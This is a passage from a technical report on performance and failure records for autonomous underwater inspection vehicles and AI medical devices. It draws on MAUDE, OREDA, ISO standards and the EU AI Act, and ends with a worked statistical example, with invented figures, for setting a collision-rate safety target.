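The classifications can be wrong too. Both reports classified as deaths concern DarioHealth customers whose families gave no reason to blame the monitor. In another case, an analysis of a patient's heart came back negative, but a later scan showed this was wrong. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, traced the error to a human analyst, but the database lists it as an injury involving the device. For a safety target, such a case would count toward the failure rate of the whole service but not of the software.

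### Recalls without a warning in the data

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tested whether reports predict recalls. They followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and combined MAUDE with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Only 52 of the devices had any report in MAUDE.

Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those had neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice. The search may have missed reports filed under other names, and a manufacturer can find a defect in its own tests before any customer does. Still, the absence of reports was weak evidence that a device was sound.

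Of the 77 devices that appeared in the data, 21 (27 percent) were recalled, compared with 22 of the 826 (3 percent) that did not appear. So the reports have some value as a warning, even though they can't be used to calculate a rate. Half of the 18 devices with a report coded "insufficient information" were recalled, which suggests that vague reports are worth following up, although the sample is small.

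### Errors that no single report can reveal

MAUDE was designed around individual events, but Babic and colleagues argue that many AI errors become visible only across a group of patients. If a program gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may have worked correctly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high, but a doctor who saw just one of those patients would have no reason to file a report.

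A doctor who finds a program useless may stop looking at its results, and nobody has to report that either. The program would then cause no recorded problems because nobody was relying on it.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also tell FDA every three months if they have significantly updated their training data or if customers have begun to use the device in substantially different conditions. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. Manufacturers of underwater detectors could likewise report a move from clear to murky water, if they knew about it.

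FDA has since launched a single platform for adverse event reports, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters* gave May 2026 as the planned date for replacing MAUDE. A common platform should make reports easier to search, but usage counts that were never collected will still be missing.

### FDA asks how to measure performance in use

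FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI devices in real clinical use, with comments due by 1 December 2025. It asked which metrics they use, where the data come from, how they handle incomplete records, and what prompts a closer investigation. It also asked how they divide the work between human reviewers and automatic monitoring, and what had made monitoring difficult.

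FDA asked for methods already in large-scale use, which suggests that it hoped to build on existing practice instead of inventing its own scheme. The request was not draft guidance and imposed no duties.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, and again asked about monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

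The most concrete step is FDA's contract with ECRI, an American nonprofit that works on patient safety, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI announced the contract on 3 December. ECRI (2026) had already extended its own problem-reporting network to AI errors in August. Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the project will analyse more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so the results will not be available soon.

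The project could fill the gap that MAUDE leaves, because a hospital can count every patient whose scan a program assessed and later look up the diagnosis. It can produce failure rates only if the hospitals do both.

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, also questioned how much protection human review gives. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he gave the example of a clinician who glances at an X-ray that AI has already interpreted. A hospital can't assume that clinicians catch serious errors just because they look at each X-ray, so it has to check separately how often they do. The same check is needed when engineers sign off a robot's inspection reports.

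### What oil companies put in a failure record

OREDA, short for Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data, began in 1981 as a project in cooperation with the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, then the regulator, to collect failure data on offshore safety equipment. In 1983 a group of oil companies took over and extended it to many other kinds of equipment, such as pumps, compressors, valves and subsea control systems. Their experience became the main basis for ISO 14224, an international standard for collecting and exchanging reliability and maintenance data in the oil and gas industry, first published in 1999.

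A record in this format links a description of the equipment to its failures and maintenance. The entries below describe a fictional seawater pump.

| Part of the record | What the company enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Type, manufacturer, model, location, operating conditions | Centrifugal pump on a platform, installed in 2019 |
| Operating time | Observation period, calendar time, hours running | 2022–2024; 26,304 calendar hours; 18,000 hours running |
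| Failure mode | How the failure showed itself | External leak |
| Cause | The physical process and what led to it | Worn seal, fitted wrongly |
| Severity | Effect on the equipment's function | Degraded |
| Maintenance | Work done, repair time, labour | Seal replaced; 6 hours; 14 person-hours |

The failure mode and the cause have separate fields because one mode can have many causes. An operator planning for leaks needs to know how often pumps leak, and an engineer trying to prevent them needs to know why they leak. The severity field distinguishes a pump that has stopped from one that shows early signs of wear. A similar field would have made the REMUS fault log much easier to interpret.

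ISO 14224 also defines an equipment boundary, which specifies the parts that belong to each item. A pump's electric motor, for example, is a separate item with its own record. Without that rule, one company might count a burnt-out motor as a pump failure and another might not, and their pumps would appear to differ in reliability.

Every item under observation has a record, including those that never fail, and this is the main advantage over MAUDE. A company that submitted records only for pumps that failed would leave out most of the operating time, and the calculated failure rate would be far too high.

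Some equipment can fail without anyone noticing. A failed gas detector looks the same as a working one when there is no gas. Companies therefore test such equipment at intervals and divide the number of failures by the number of tests to estimate the probability that it will fail when needed. An ML detector that overlooks cracks presents much the same problem, and companies could test it with planted targets, just as they test a gas detector with gas.

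### Calculating a failure rate from pooled records

For similar equipment in similar conditions, the failure rate λ is the number of failures n divided by the total time in service τ:

λ = n / τ

OREDA's handbooks give failure rates per million hours. The pump in the table had one failure, which gives 38 failures per million calendar hours or 56 per million running hours, so anyone reporting a rate has to state which kind of time it uses. The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, so it would understate failures in a new pump with manufacturing defects or in one near the end of its life.

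Equipment from several companies is rarely that similar. OREDA therefore uses a second method that lets each group of equipment have its own underlying rate. Suppose three operators pool their records for the same model of thruster.

| Operator | Hours in service | Failures | Failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 4,000 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 15,000 | 27 | 1.8 |

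The simple average of 1.8 mostly reflects operator A, which supplied two-thirds of the hours. The OREDA method first measures how far each operator's failures depart from what that average would predict:

V = sum of (nᵢ − λτᵢ)² / τᵢ

Here nᵢ and τᵢ are each operator's failures and hours, with hours counted in thousands. V comes to 22.4. If the three operators shared one underlying rate, chance alone would produce a value of about 3.6, which is λ times one less than the number of operators. The excess gives an estimate of the variance between operators:

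σ² = S₁ × (V − (k − 1)λ) / (S₁² − S₂)

In this formula k is the number of operators, S₁ is the sum of their hours and S₂ is the sum of the squares of their hours. The result is 2.6, so the operators' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 1.6 failures per 1,000 hours. Finally, the method averages the three operators' rates again, giving each the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (λ/τᵢ + σ²)

Operator A still has the largest weight, but it no longer dominates the average, which rises from 1.8 to 2.7. If V had shown no excess, the method would set σ² to zero and return the simple average.

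A fourth operator about to buy these thrusters should plan with both 2.7 and the wide spread around it, because it has no reason to expect its crews and waters to resemble A's. The spread is uncertain because it comes from only three operators, but a pooled figure without it would have hidden a fivefold difference. A single average for gliders would similarly hide the gap between Spray's developers and the European laboratories.

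### Why competitors agreed to share

Good valves rarely fail seriously, so one company might need decades to record enough serious failures to calculate a useful rate. Companies already needed these rates for the risk analyses they used in designing platforms, and pooling gave each company data from many times its own operating experience for a share of the cost. The regulator's role in starting the project must also have helped.

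Confidentiality made sharing failure data less risky for companies. Members can use the detailed database, while everyone else gets handbooks with pooled figures that don't identify the companies or installations behind them. This makes it harder for a company's equipment failures to embarrass it, but outsiders can't check the original records or find out which manufacturer's pump performed worst.

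OREDA's members also compete mainly in producing oil and gas, so a pump's poor record reflects on its manufacturer at least as much as on the oil company that bought it. But a published miss rate for robotic inspections would describe the service that inspection firms sell. The asset owners who buy those inspections are more like OREDA's members, and some are the same companies.

Reporting to MAUDE is compulsory and the reports are public, but they cover only events. OREDA is voluntary and its details are private, but its records include exposure, which makes it better for setting a safety target. MAUDE is more useful for spotting a dangerous product early because its reports name the product.

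### The new ISO standard for AUVs

In February 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20682:2026, a standard on the risk and reliability of AUVs. According to a 2023 project summary, one reason for the standard was that the risk of failure at sea was "not commonly discussed as a standard summary of information".

The standard covers sensors, communication devices and other parts that directly affect the vehicle's "digital mission". It describes the typical modules of an AUV, planning and testing missions in simulation, fault trees, and strategies for reducing risk, including search and recovery and the safety case. According to ISO's abstract, it excludes batteries, electric motors and underwater gliders, the last because they use "a narrowly modifiable set of operational commands". The standard therefore omits vehicles with some of the best published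 failure records, as well as parts whose failure can end a mission.

The standard's contents list has no clause devoted to operational records. A short clause on product identification and traceability describes common data formats as a basis for exchanging information over a product's life, which could help companies link a fault to a particular unit. The openly published clauses don't call for operators to record faults, missions or hours, but the later clauses on dependability engineering and safety cases might.

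The standard's example of a difficult mission, in which an AUV called Explorer is used after an oil spill, shows what such records could add. The calculation gives each of the vehicle's control planes, or movable fins, a 2 percent chance of jamming and a 0.1 percent chance of moving wrongly. The 2 percent is an estimate based on a recollection that there had been few jams, some of them caused by squid or kelp. An operator would need 149 independent uses in a row without a jam to show with 95 percent confidence that the true figure is below 2 percent, and a fault log could record them.

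The standard describes the failure of a sensor that only gathers data as "not critically detrimental to the mission", because the operator can repeat the measurement or fill the gap from nearby readings. This reasoning is reasonable for water temperature but fits weld inspection poorly, because filling the gap would mean assuming that the uninspected steel is as sound as the steel on either side.

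### Data duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to collect performance data only for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. For an AUV, these would usually be the manufacturer and the operator.

Providers must build the system to log relevant events automatically. They must also run a post-market monitoring system that actively collects and analyses performance data, including data from deployers, throughout the AI system's life. They must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner in the gravest cases. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

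The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is short for inspection, because an owner may discover a missed crack years later, after the logs have been deleted. The Act also doesn't require anyone to publish a failure rate or measure how well people did the same job.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

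Underwater inspection isn't on the list of uses. The nearest entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A detector that inspects a gas pipeline or a power cable might qualify if the owner relies on it to keep the supply safe. But the Act's examples are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms, which are quite different from a report that an engineer reads weeks after a dive. The entry doesn't mention ship hulls, harbour walls or oil pipelines.

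An AUV could also come under the Act as a product if its AI has a safety function and EU product law requires an outside body to assess it. An obstacle-avoidance system is more likely to qualify than a crack detector because its purpose is to prevent collisions. The 2024 text included machinery law among the relevant product laws, but lawmakers argued over machinery while amending it, so a manufacturer would have to check the amended text. Vehicles used only for military purposes, such as a navy's mine hunters, are exempt.

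Most inspection AUVs therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, though those that inspect gas pipelines or power cables may not. In the inspection contract, an asset owner can still ask for the records that the Act would require, and for the logs to be kept longer than six months.

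## Why records are scarce and what each party should keep

An asset owner who wants an inspection contract to require performance records has to know which ones to ask for, and it helps to know why they don't already exist. Some of the usual explanations account for why a new AUV has a short record, but not for why records are missing for the divers and pilots who did the work before it.

### Few vehicles and rare losses

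*Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 150 papers and concluded that limited data are the main challenge in the field. AUVs usually cost more to build than drones or cars, there are fewer of them, and their missions are short. This explanation fits the early Autosub record of 240 missions in about four years, but it is less convincing today because programmes worldwide have deployed gliders more than 3,000 times and HII has delivered more than 750 REMUS vehicles. Neither total comes with a count of failures. A shortage of vehicles also can't explain the missing human baseline, since conventional ROVs work on the Norwegian shelf every day.

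Autonomous surface ships have a similar shortage, as one would expect in a new field. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* and found that a lack of historical data constrains risk models for these ships. Engineers can partly work around this by looking for unsafe commands in the design instead of counting past accidents, but Zhang and colleagues say the results still need checking against real experience.

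Any single owner loses few vehicles, so the Autosub and REMUS teams turned to experts. Brito and Griffiths note that experts often have no statistics on past failures either. Chen and colleagues list six accidents with underwater vehicles between 2003 and 2019. One was the American vehicle ABE, lost off Chile on its 222nd dive, and another was a Hugin that its crew recovered from the seabed after four days. The list doesn't include the number of dives that ended safely, so it can't be used to calculate a loss rate.

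Operators can solve much of this problem by pooling their records. The European glider laboratories had ten losses between them, enough to estimate a rough loss rate. Griffiths and colleagues thought that counting missions and losses in each environment would be difficult for one AUV operator but possible as a community effort. Rarity also doesn't excuse the lack of data on common events, such as missed defects. Inspectors in the HSE trial on land missed 44 percent of the defects, so measuring a miss rate doesn't take decades.

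### Work that nobody logged as performance

American police recorded crashes for their own purposes long before anyone needed a baseline for robotaxis. By contrast, an ROV crew's report describes the condition of the steel but not how well the crew inspected it, and nobody outside the job has a reason to count what the crew missed. This is probably the main reason there is no human baseline for underwater inspection. The ICON trials show that researchers can measure inspectors' performance when someone pays for it.

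Data on piloting are scarce too. Wu and colleagues knew of no public dataset that paired real pilots' joystick commands with the vehicle's observations and a description of the task in words. They say such data are costly to collect at scale because the work takes a vehicle and a skilled pilot. But a commercial ROV crew already has both, so saving the commands along with the video should add little to the cost of a dive. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in research on people and machines navigating together at the surface, which has no comprehensive database like the public ones for autonomous cars.

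Missed defects are harder to count than joystick commands because someone has to establish which defects were there. Dong and colleagues list this among the inherent difficulties of assessing ML software. The University of York's *Defining understanding requirements*, guidance on fault diagnosis in marine robots, says that labelling every record can be "prohibitively expensive or time-consuming". These difficulties explain why miss rates are unavailable for both people and robots, but not why operators publish so few counts of aborts, collisions and hours underwater, which need no labelled images.

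After a robot acts autonomously, it is also hard to establish whether the action was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* gives the example of a car's safety monitor that brakes. If nothing bad happens, this doesn't show that braking was necessary. The same applies to an AUV that turns away from what its detector identified as an obstacle. Reviewers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the turn, and their answer depends on how well they can model the vehicle's motion. They can't do this if the operator has deleted the sensor data from before the turn.

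### Secrecy and the lack of a duty to report

Griffiths and colleagues wrote in 2009 that operators had shared few detailed fault histories of commercial AUVs, whereas armed forces in the United States and Israel had kept and pooled drone records that helped to improve reliability over two decades. AUV companies have to agree to share their records because no single owner can order them to report, as an air force can with the units in its own fleet.

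*Marine Engine Fault Dataset* (Bahoo Toroody, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the obstacles to obtaining data on ship machinery. Shipowners, operators, manufacturers and service companies each own some of the data, and they worry about confidentiality, liability and cybersecurity. Researchers studying marine gas turbines have had to test their methods on NASA data about aircraft engines, which run under quite different conditions.

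Records are also scarce for reasons other than secrecy. On the forum of Blue Robotics, which makes the BlueROV2, a user called surya65321 asked in *BlueROV2 equipment operational logs for analysis* for a database of logs showing how sensors and motors perform. A company representative replied that they knew of no consolidated database, that people seldom share logs and often do so privately, and that the company planned to make public sharing easier. Many research teams use the BlueROV2 and have less to lose commercially by sharing logs than an inspection firm does, but they seem to lack a common place to send them and a habit of noting what was wrong with the vehicle at the time.

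Other cases also weaken the argument that secrecy keeps records scarce. California Polytechnic State University put the fault log of its REMUS vehicles online, Waymo publishes its mileage, and competing oil companies pool equipment failure data through OREDA.

A legal duty to report would help only if it covered exposure (how much the systems are used) as well as events. The American rules for automated cars and medical devices don't require exposure data, though OREDA's voluntary records include it.

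### Definitions and software updates

Inconsistent definitions make records hard to combine, as the disagreement over gliders shows, though they don't stop anyone from keeping them. Even a familiar statistic can be the same for different patterns of faults. Griffiths and colleagues follow US Army practice and define the mean time between faults as total hours divided by total faults. The REMUS figure of 1.28 hours would be the same whether the faults had come at regular intervals or all on a few bad days.

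Records can also be attributed to the wrong vehicle. In their review, Chen and colleagues attribute the 1996–2000 Autosub missions to Autosub3, a later vehicle. Anyone who relied on the review would wrongly add 240 missions to Autosub3's record.

Frequent software updates are a more serious obstacle. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that engineers should document every change to an AI system and retest the affected parts, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid. If updates come as often as in Project AMMO, each version may be replaced before it builds up a useful record. But updates don't affect divers' records, and most don't affect the record of a thruster or a hull seal.

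Records of how an old AUV failed can be useful even when its failure rate is a poor guide to a modern vehicle's. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) recreates faults, such as a shift of mass, from the field history of Odyssey II to test whether language models can diagnose them. Odyssey II was an early AUV from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that worked in the Arctic and the deep ocean.

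### What each party should keep

An automatic log is not enough. In *Safety performance monitoring of autonomous marine systems*, Thieme and Utne examined nine missions that a Norwegian university's REMUS 100 made in 2015. One ended early because of a thruster failure, but nobody had recorded the cause or how the crew responded, so an analyst can count the abort but can't learn from it how to prevent another.

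The order of events can be unclear too. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026) draws on experience at NATO's maritime research centre to describe faults that are minor on their own, such as a program restarting, a sound link weakening or a sensor losing track of the seabed. Together these can make the vehicle's navigation doubtful, and operators have to work out which came first from logs that are not synchronised. Synchronising all the logs to one clock before the dive would save much of that work.

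The table sets out what each party should keep. "Inferred" marks items that follow from comparing the cases, not from a published recommendation.

| Party | What to keep | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Software and model versions, with every change and its date | Pan and colleagues |
| Manufacturer | Training conditions: sites, water clarity, sensors, kinds of defect | Inferred |
| Manufacturer | Known faults and the correction for each | Pan and colleagues |
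| Manufacturer | Fleet totals: vehicles in use, hours, losses, retirements | Pan and colleagues for vehicles and hours; the rest inferred |
| Operator | Every mission, with hours, distance and whether the vehicle came back | Griffiths and colleagues |
| Operator | Depth, current, temperature and water clarity | University of York |
| Operator | Each fault's type, time and duration | Chen and colleagues |
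| Operator | Each fault's cause and the action taken | Thieme and Utne |
| Operator | Aborts, and whether the crew or the vehicle started them | Griffiths and colleagues |
| Operator | Pilot takeovers and other interventions | Pan and colleagues |
| Operator | Near misses: seabed contacts and closest approach to the asset | Thieme and Utne for seabed contacts; closest approach inferred |
| Operator | Crew size, shift length and workload | Celi and colleagues for workload; the rest inferred |
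| Operator | The detector's output and the sensor data behind it | *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* |
| End user | Confirmed defects, with size, place and method of confirmation | Inferred |
| End user | Missed defects and false alarms, counted separately | *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* |
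| End user | Damage to the asset during the inspection | Inferred |
| End user | Results of earlier diver and ROV inspections | Dong and colleagues |

Pan and colleagues cover AI systems in general, and the study of data fidelity concerns cars, so applying their advice to AUVs is a further inference. Celi and colleagues propose measuring operator workload to judge whether a language model helps the crew. Workload belongs in the routine record too, since overload affects how well ROV crews perform.

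The conditions matter even for faults that seem purely mechanical. In an example from the University of York's guidance, an AUV's operator noticed unusual patterns in the battery voltage, state of charge and rudder angle. Strong water currents from the side had caused them. Without a record of those currents, an analyst could easily have blamed a failing battery.

All three parties should use the same mission numbers, software version names and labels for each weld or anode. Otherwise, when an owner finds a crack that the detector missed, nobody can trace the error to a particular dive.

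The parties also have to agree on how long to keep the data. Mission details and results should be kept as long as the asset's own inspection history. Keeping all the video that long may cost too much, so an operator could keep only the footage around every detection, intervention and fault, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate missed detections.

### Indicators that give a warning before a loss

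An operator who tracks only losses learns of a problem only after losing a vehicle. Thieme and Utne therefore adapted methods from other high-risk industries to propose 16 safety indicators for an AUV. Five are outcome indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong. The other 11 are early-warning, or leading, indicators, which track whether the equipment, crew and procedures that prevent a loss are in good order. The table gives examples.

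| Indicator | Kind | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary or permanent losses of the vehicle | Outcome | Monthly |
| Missions with an unplanned loss of contact for over 30 minutes | Outcome | Monthly |
| Leaks that the water sensors did not detect | Outcome | Monthly |
| Share of time that critical sensors work without fault | Early warning | During or after each mission |
| Contacts with the seabed per hour | Early warning | After each mission |
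| Share of recoveries completed within 15 minutes | Early warning | Monthly |
| Share of missions whose hazards the crew discussed beforehand | Early warning | Monthly |

Thieme and Utne chose indicators that were clearly connected to safety, could be measured repeatedly with data that was available or could be collected, and would be hard to manipulate. They rejected the number of critical faults that failed to trigger an abort, because people could disagree about which faults were critical and a crew could improve its score by reclassifying them.

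Each indicator also needs thresholds and a planned response. A critical sensor gets the best rating if it works at least 99.5 percent of the time, and the worst if it works 97.5 percent of the time or less. On a ten-hour mission, these thresholds correspond to 3 and 15 minutes of faulty operation. After a bad rating, the operator has to find the cause and prevent it from happening again.

In the nine REMUS missions, the indicator for seabed contacts was informative. The vehicle touched the bottom or came too close to it on three missions, and much more often on one of them, which suggests that the crew had not planned well for the terrain. The sensor indicator provided no useful information because no critical sensor failed, and Thieme and Utne suggested reviewing whether to keep it.

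Outcome indicators for rare events have a similar weakness. If a vehicle has one undetected leak every five years, its monthly leak rating will be perfect in 59 months out of 60. A good rating over a few months is therefore weak evidence that the sensors would detect a leak.

Thieme and Utne acknowledge that they inferred rather than demonstrated the connection between their indicators and safety. An operator can use the indicators to decide what to fix, but shouldn't convert them into a probability of loss. To find out whether the indicators are predictive, operators would have to compare them with later faults and losses over many missions.

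None of the 16 indicators measures whether an ML detector correctly identifies what is in front of it. For an inspection AUV, sensible additions would be the share of planted targets it finds and how often its findings differ from a human reviewer's. An increase in these differences could reveal a bad update or unusually murky water before anyone discovers a missed crack.

### How to summarise the record

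According to Pan and colleagues, incident reports that omit how much the system was used can still help engineers classify causes, but nobody should calculate a failure rate from them.

The exposure data has to include missions on which nothing happened. The Norwegian REMUS aborted one of its nine missions, or 11 percent. If the university had recorded only the missions that went wrong, the rate would have been 100 percent. The 11 percent figure is still very uncertain because there were so few missions, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 48 percent.

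A record with no events still gives an upper limit. If n independent missions all end without a loss, the highest loss rate consistent with that record at 95 percent confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 189 REMUS missions in California had no losses, so the loss rate is probably below 1.6 percent per mission. Reporting that limit and the number of missions is much more useful to a buyer than reporting only "no losses". The limit applies only to missions like these, which were mostly coastal.

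Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when faults come in clusters. Suppose an AUV makes ten missions of equal length and has one fault on each of nine and 11 faults on the tenth, when a storm stirs up the water. The average is two per mission. If the faults were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 1.1 to 2.9. To check for clustering, analysts calculate

φ = [sum of (yᵢ − μ)² / μ] / (n − 1)

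Here yᵢ is the number of faults on mission i, μ is the average and n is the number of missions. If faults were independent, φ would be about 1, but for this record it is 5. Multiplying the margin of error by the square root of φ widens the interval to between almost 0 and 4. More than half the faults happened on one day, so the average can't be estimated precisely from this record.

Pan and colleagues show how this can change a conclusion. They studied disengagements, or exits from automated driving, in California road tests from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2 percent a month. But φ was 2.03, and after the correction the data were consistent with anything from a 5 percent monthly fall to a 1 percent rise. An AUV manufacturer that claims steady improvement should run the same check.

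Results also need a breakdown by condition and software version. Small groups will have wide uncertainty intervals, so it is best to publish counts as well as percentages. Readers can then combine groups where that makes sense.

The type of error also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* gives an invented log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. A less detailed log would show four failures without their types. The paper finds that such a log can dangerously overstate the software's reliability, even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

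Finally, the parties should agree on definitions before they start counting. In the REMUS log, the vehicle aborted on 28 missions without an order from the crew. The crew ordered 31 aborts, some because a sailboat was nearby or they wanted to finish early. A company that counted both kinds would appear about twice as unreliable as one that counted only the vehicle's own aborts.

### Objections to keeping and sharing records

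The work of keeping records is a problem for small operators. Thieme and Utne admit that their system may be too demanding for an organisation with a single REMUS 100. According to their list of data sources, the vehicle's fault logs already contained the data for only two of the 16 indicators. A small team could start with those two and a one-page form for each mission, covering the hours, conditions, software version, interventions and outcome. Reviewers could label a random sample of images instead of all of them.

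Software could reduce the work further. Celi and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn logs and alarms into a short chronology and rank the likely causes of a fault. They warn that these models can invent details or get the order of events wrong. A person would have to check the chronology against the logs before it became part of the permanent record, but checking it should still be quicker than writing one from scratch.

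Liability is harder to deal with, because an inspection company that records its own misses creates evidence that the owner could use against it. The owner could agree in the contract not to penalise misses that the company reports itself, unless the company was negligent. This would protect the company from the owner, but probably not from a court or from other people harmed by a leak. Some companies would still prefer not to look for their misses, so the owner should do some of the checking.

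Confidentiality is easier to protect if companies send their records to a trusted intermediary. The intermediary could match the three parties' records by mission number, remove the names and publish pooled rates, much as OREDA does for equipment. Asset owners are in the best position to start such a scheme because they buy inspections from several companies and hold the evidence of what those companies missed. They could make taking part a condition of the contract.

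Readers could sometimes identify a company even with its name removed. If only one company runs a certain AUV in murky harbours, people in the industry will know whose miss rate it is. The third party could publish a figure only when it covers at least three companies, but this would hide results for the rarest conditions, where buyers most need them. It could instead let buyers see those results under a confidentiality agreement.

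A third party would also have to prevent companies from submitting records only of missions that went well. Asset owners have a list of every inspection they paid for, so comparing that list with the submitted mission numbers would reveal any missing missions. There is no obvious equivalent of this check for OREDA's equipment records.

Pan and colleagues suggest registries that record how many AI systems are in use and for how many hours. This may be an easier first step than sharing faults, because the totals don't reveal anyone's failures. Combined with faults reported elsewhere, the totals could be used to calculate fault rates, though they can't show how safe a vehicle is on their own.

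Security is a good reason to withhold some details, since a list of unrepaired cracks in a gas pipeline could help a saboteur. But an owner could publish how often a robot misses defects in murky water without giving the pipeline's location or the inspection date. It could also delay publication until it has repaired the defects. Navies could pool their records internally, as armed forces have done with drones.

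Researchers can avoid most of these objections by creating faults deliberately. Bahoo Toroody and colleagues covered a marine engine's air filter with tape, welded injector holes shut and blew air into the cooling-water pump, then published the measurements. No shipowner had to admit to a breakdown, and the researchers knew the exact cause of each fault. An AUV manufacturer could do the same with a damaged propeller or a dirty camera lens and publish how its software responds. But the experimenters decide how often these faults occur, so only records from real missions can show their frequency at sea.

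## From records to a safety target, a worked example

An asset owner can use records of human performance to calculate a safety target and the number of dives a robot needs to show that it meets the target. No published record of underwater inspection is complete enough to use here, so the owner below and all its figures are invented.

The owner has reports from 2,000 ROV inspection dives on its steel foundations. The ROV accidentally hit the structure on four of those dives, so the human baseline is 0.002 contacts per dive, or 1 in 500. With only four contacts, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.0005 to 0.005. The owner wants to replace the ROVs with AUVs that hit the structure no more often. It counts every unintended contact, even if there is no visible damage, and will set a separate target for missed defects.

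### Which rate should become the target?

If the owner chose 0.005 and the crews' true rate was 0.0005, the owner could accept a robot that hits the structure ten times as often as the crews do. Choosing 0.0005 would almost rule that out, but a robot that is better than the crews could then stay out of service for years.

The best estimate, 0.002, is a sensible starting point if the owner treats it as provisional. Reading more ROV reports would also improve the baseline, and would probably cost much less than extra AUV dives. If another 6,000 reports showed the same rate, the owner would have 16 contacts in 8,000 dives, and the interval would narrow to 0.0011 to 0.0032.

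### How many dives does the robot need?

The owner can plan the trial with the zero-event rule, which also gave the upper limit on the REMUS loss rate. If a robot has a chance p of hitting the structure on each dive, its chance of making n independent dives without a contact is (1 − p)ⁿ. A contact-free record supports a rate below p with 95 percent confidence if a robot with rate p would achieve that record at most 5 percent of the time:

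(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small rates this is close to 3/p. A target of 0.002 needs 1,497 dives without a contact. If one contact occurs, the owner has to add the chance of exactly one contact to the chance of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Target, contacts per dive | Dives needed with no contact | Dives needed with one contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0051 (upper end of the human interval) | about 590 | about 930 |
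| 0.002 (best estimate) | about 1,500 | about 2,400 |
| 0.000545 (lower end) | about 5,500 | about 8,700 |

Ten AUVs that each make 150 dives a year would need one year to reach 1,500 dives and almost four to reach 5,500. The university would have needed about eight times its 189 missions, all without a loss, to lower the REMUS limit from 1.6 to 0.2 percent per mission.

These tests protect the owner from accepting a bad robot, but they often reject a good one. A robot with half the crews' contact rate has only a 22 percent chance of completing 1,497 dives without a contact. A robot with a tenth of the crews' rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. To give the first robot an 80 percent chance of passing, the owner would need to plan for about 9,700 dives and allow up to 12 contacts.

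Meeting the target also doesn't prove that the robot is better than the crews, because the crews' true rate is uncertain. A direct comparison of the two records would need about 2,230 contact-free robot dives to show that the robot is better. With fewer, chance could too easily explain why all four contacts happened on ROV dives.

### The same calculation for cars

The best-known application of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, which asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover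 that distance.

That is the easiest case. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. If they were only 5 percent safer, they would have to drive 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, and that simulation and other methods might still leave uncertainty.

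Common events take much less driving to assess. Reported injuries occur at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough, and the fleet could drive that far in two months. Waymo's later record fits this pattern, as it provides strong evidence on injuries but not on deaths.

An underwater operator should likewise start with events that happen often enough to count, such as contacts or close approaches, because demonstrating a low rate of ruptured pipelines would take far more dives.

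### Giving the detector its share of the target

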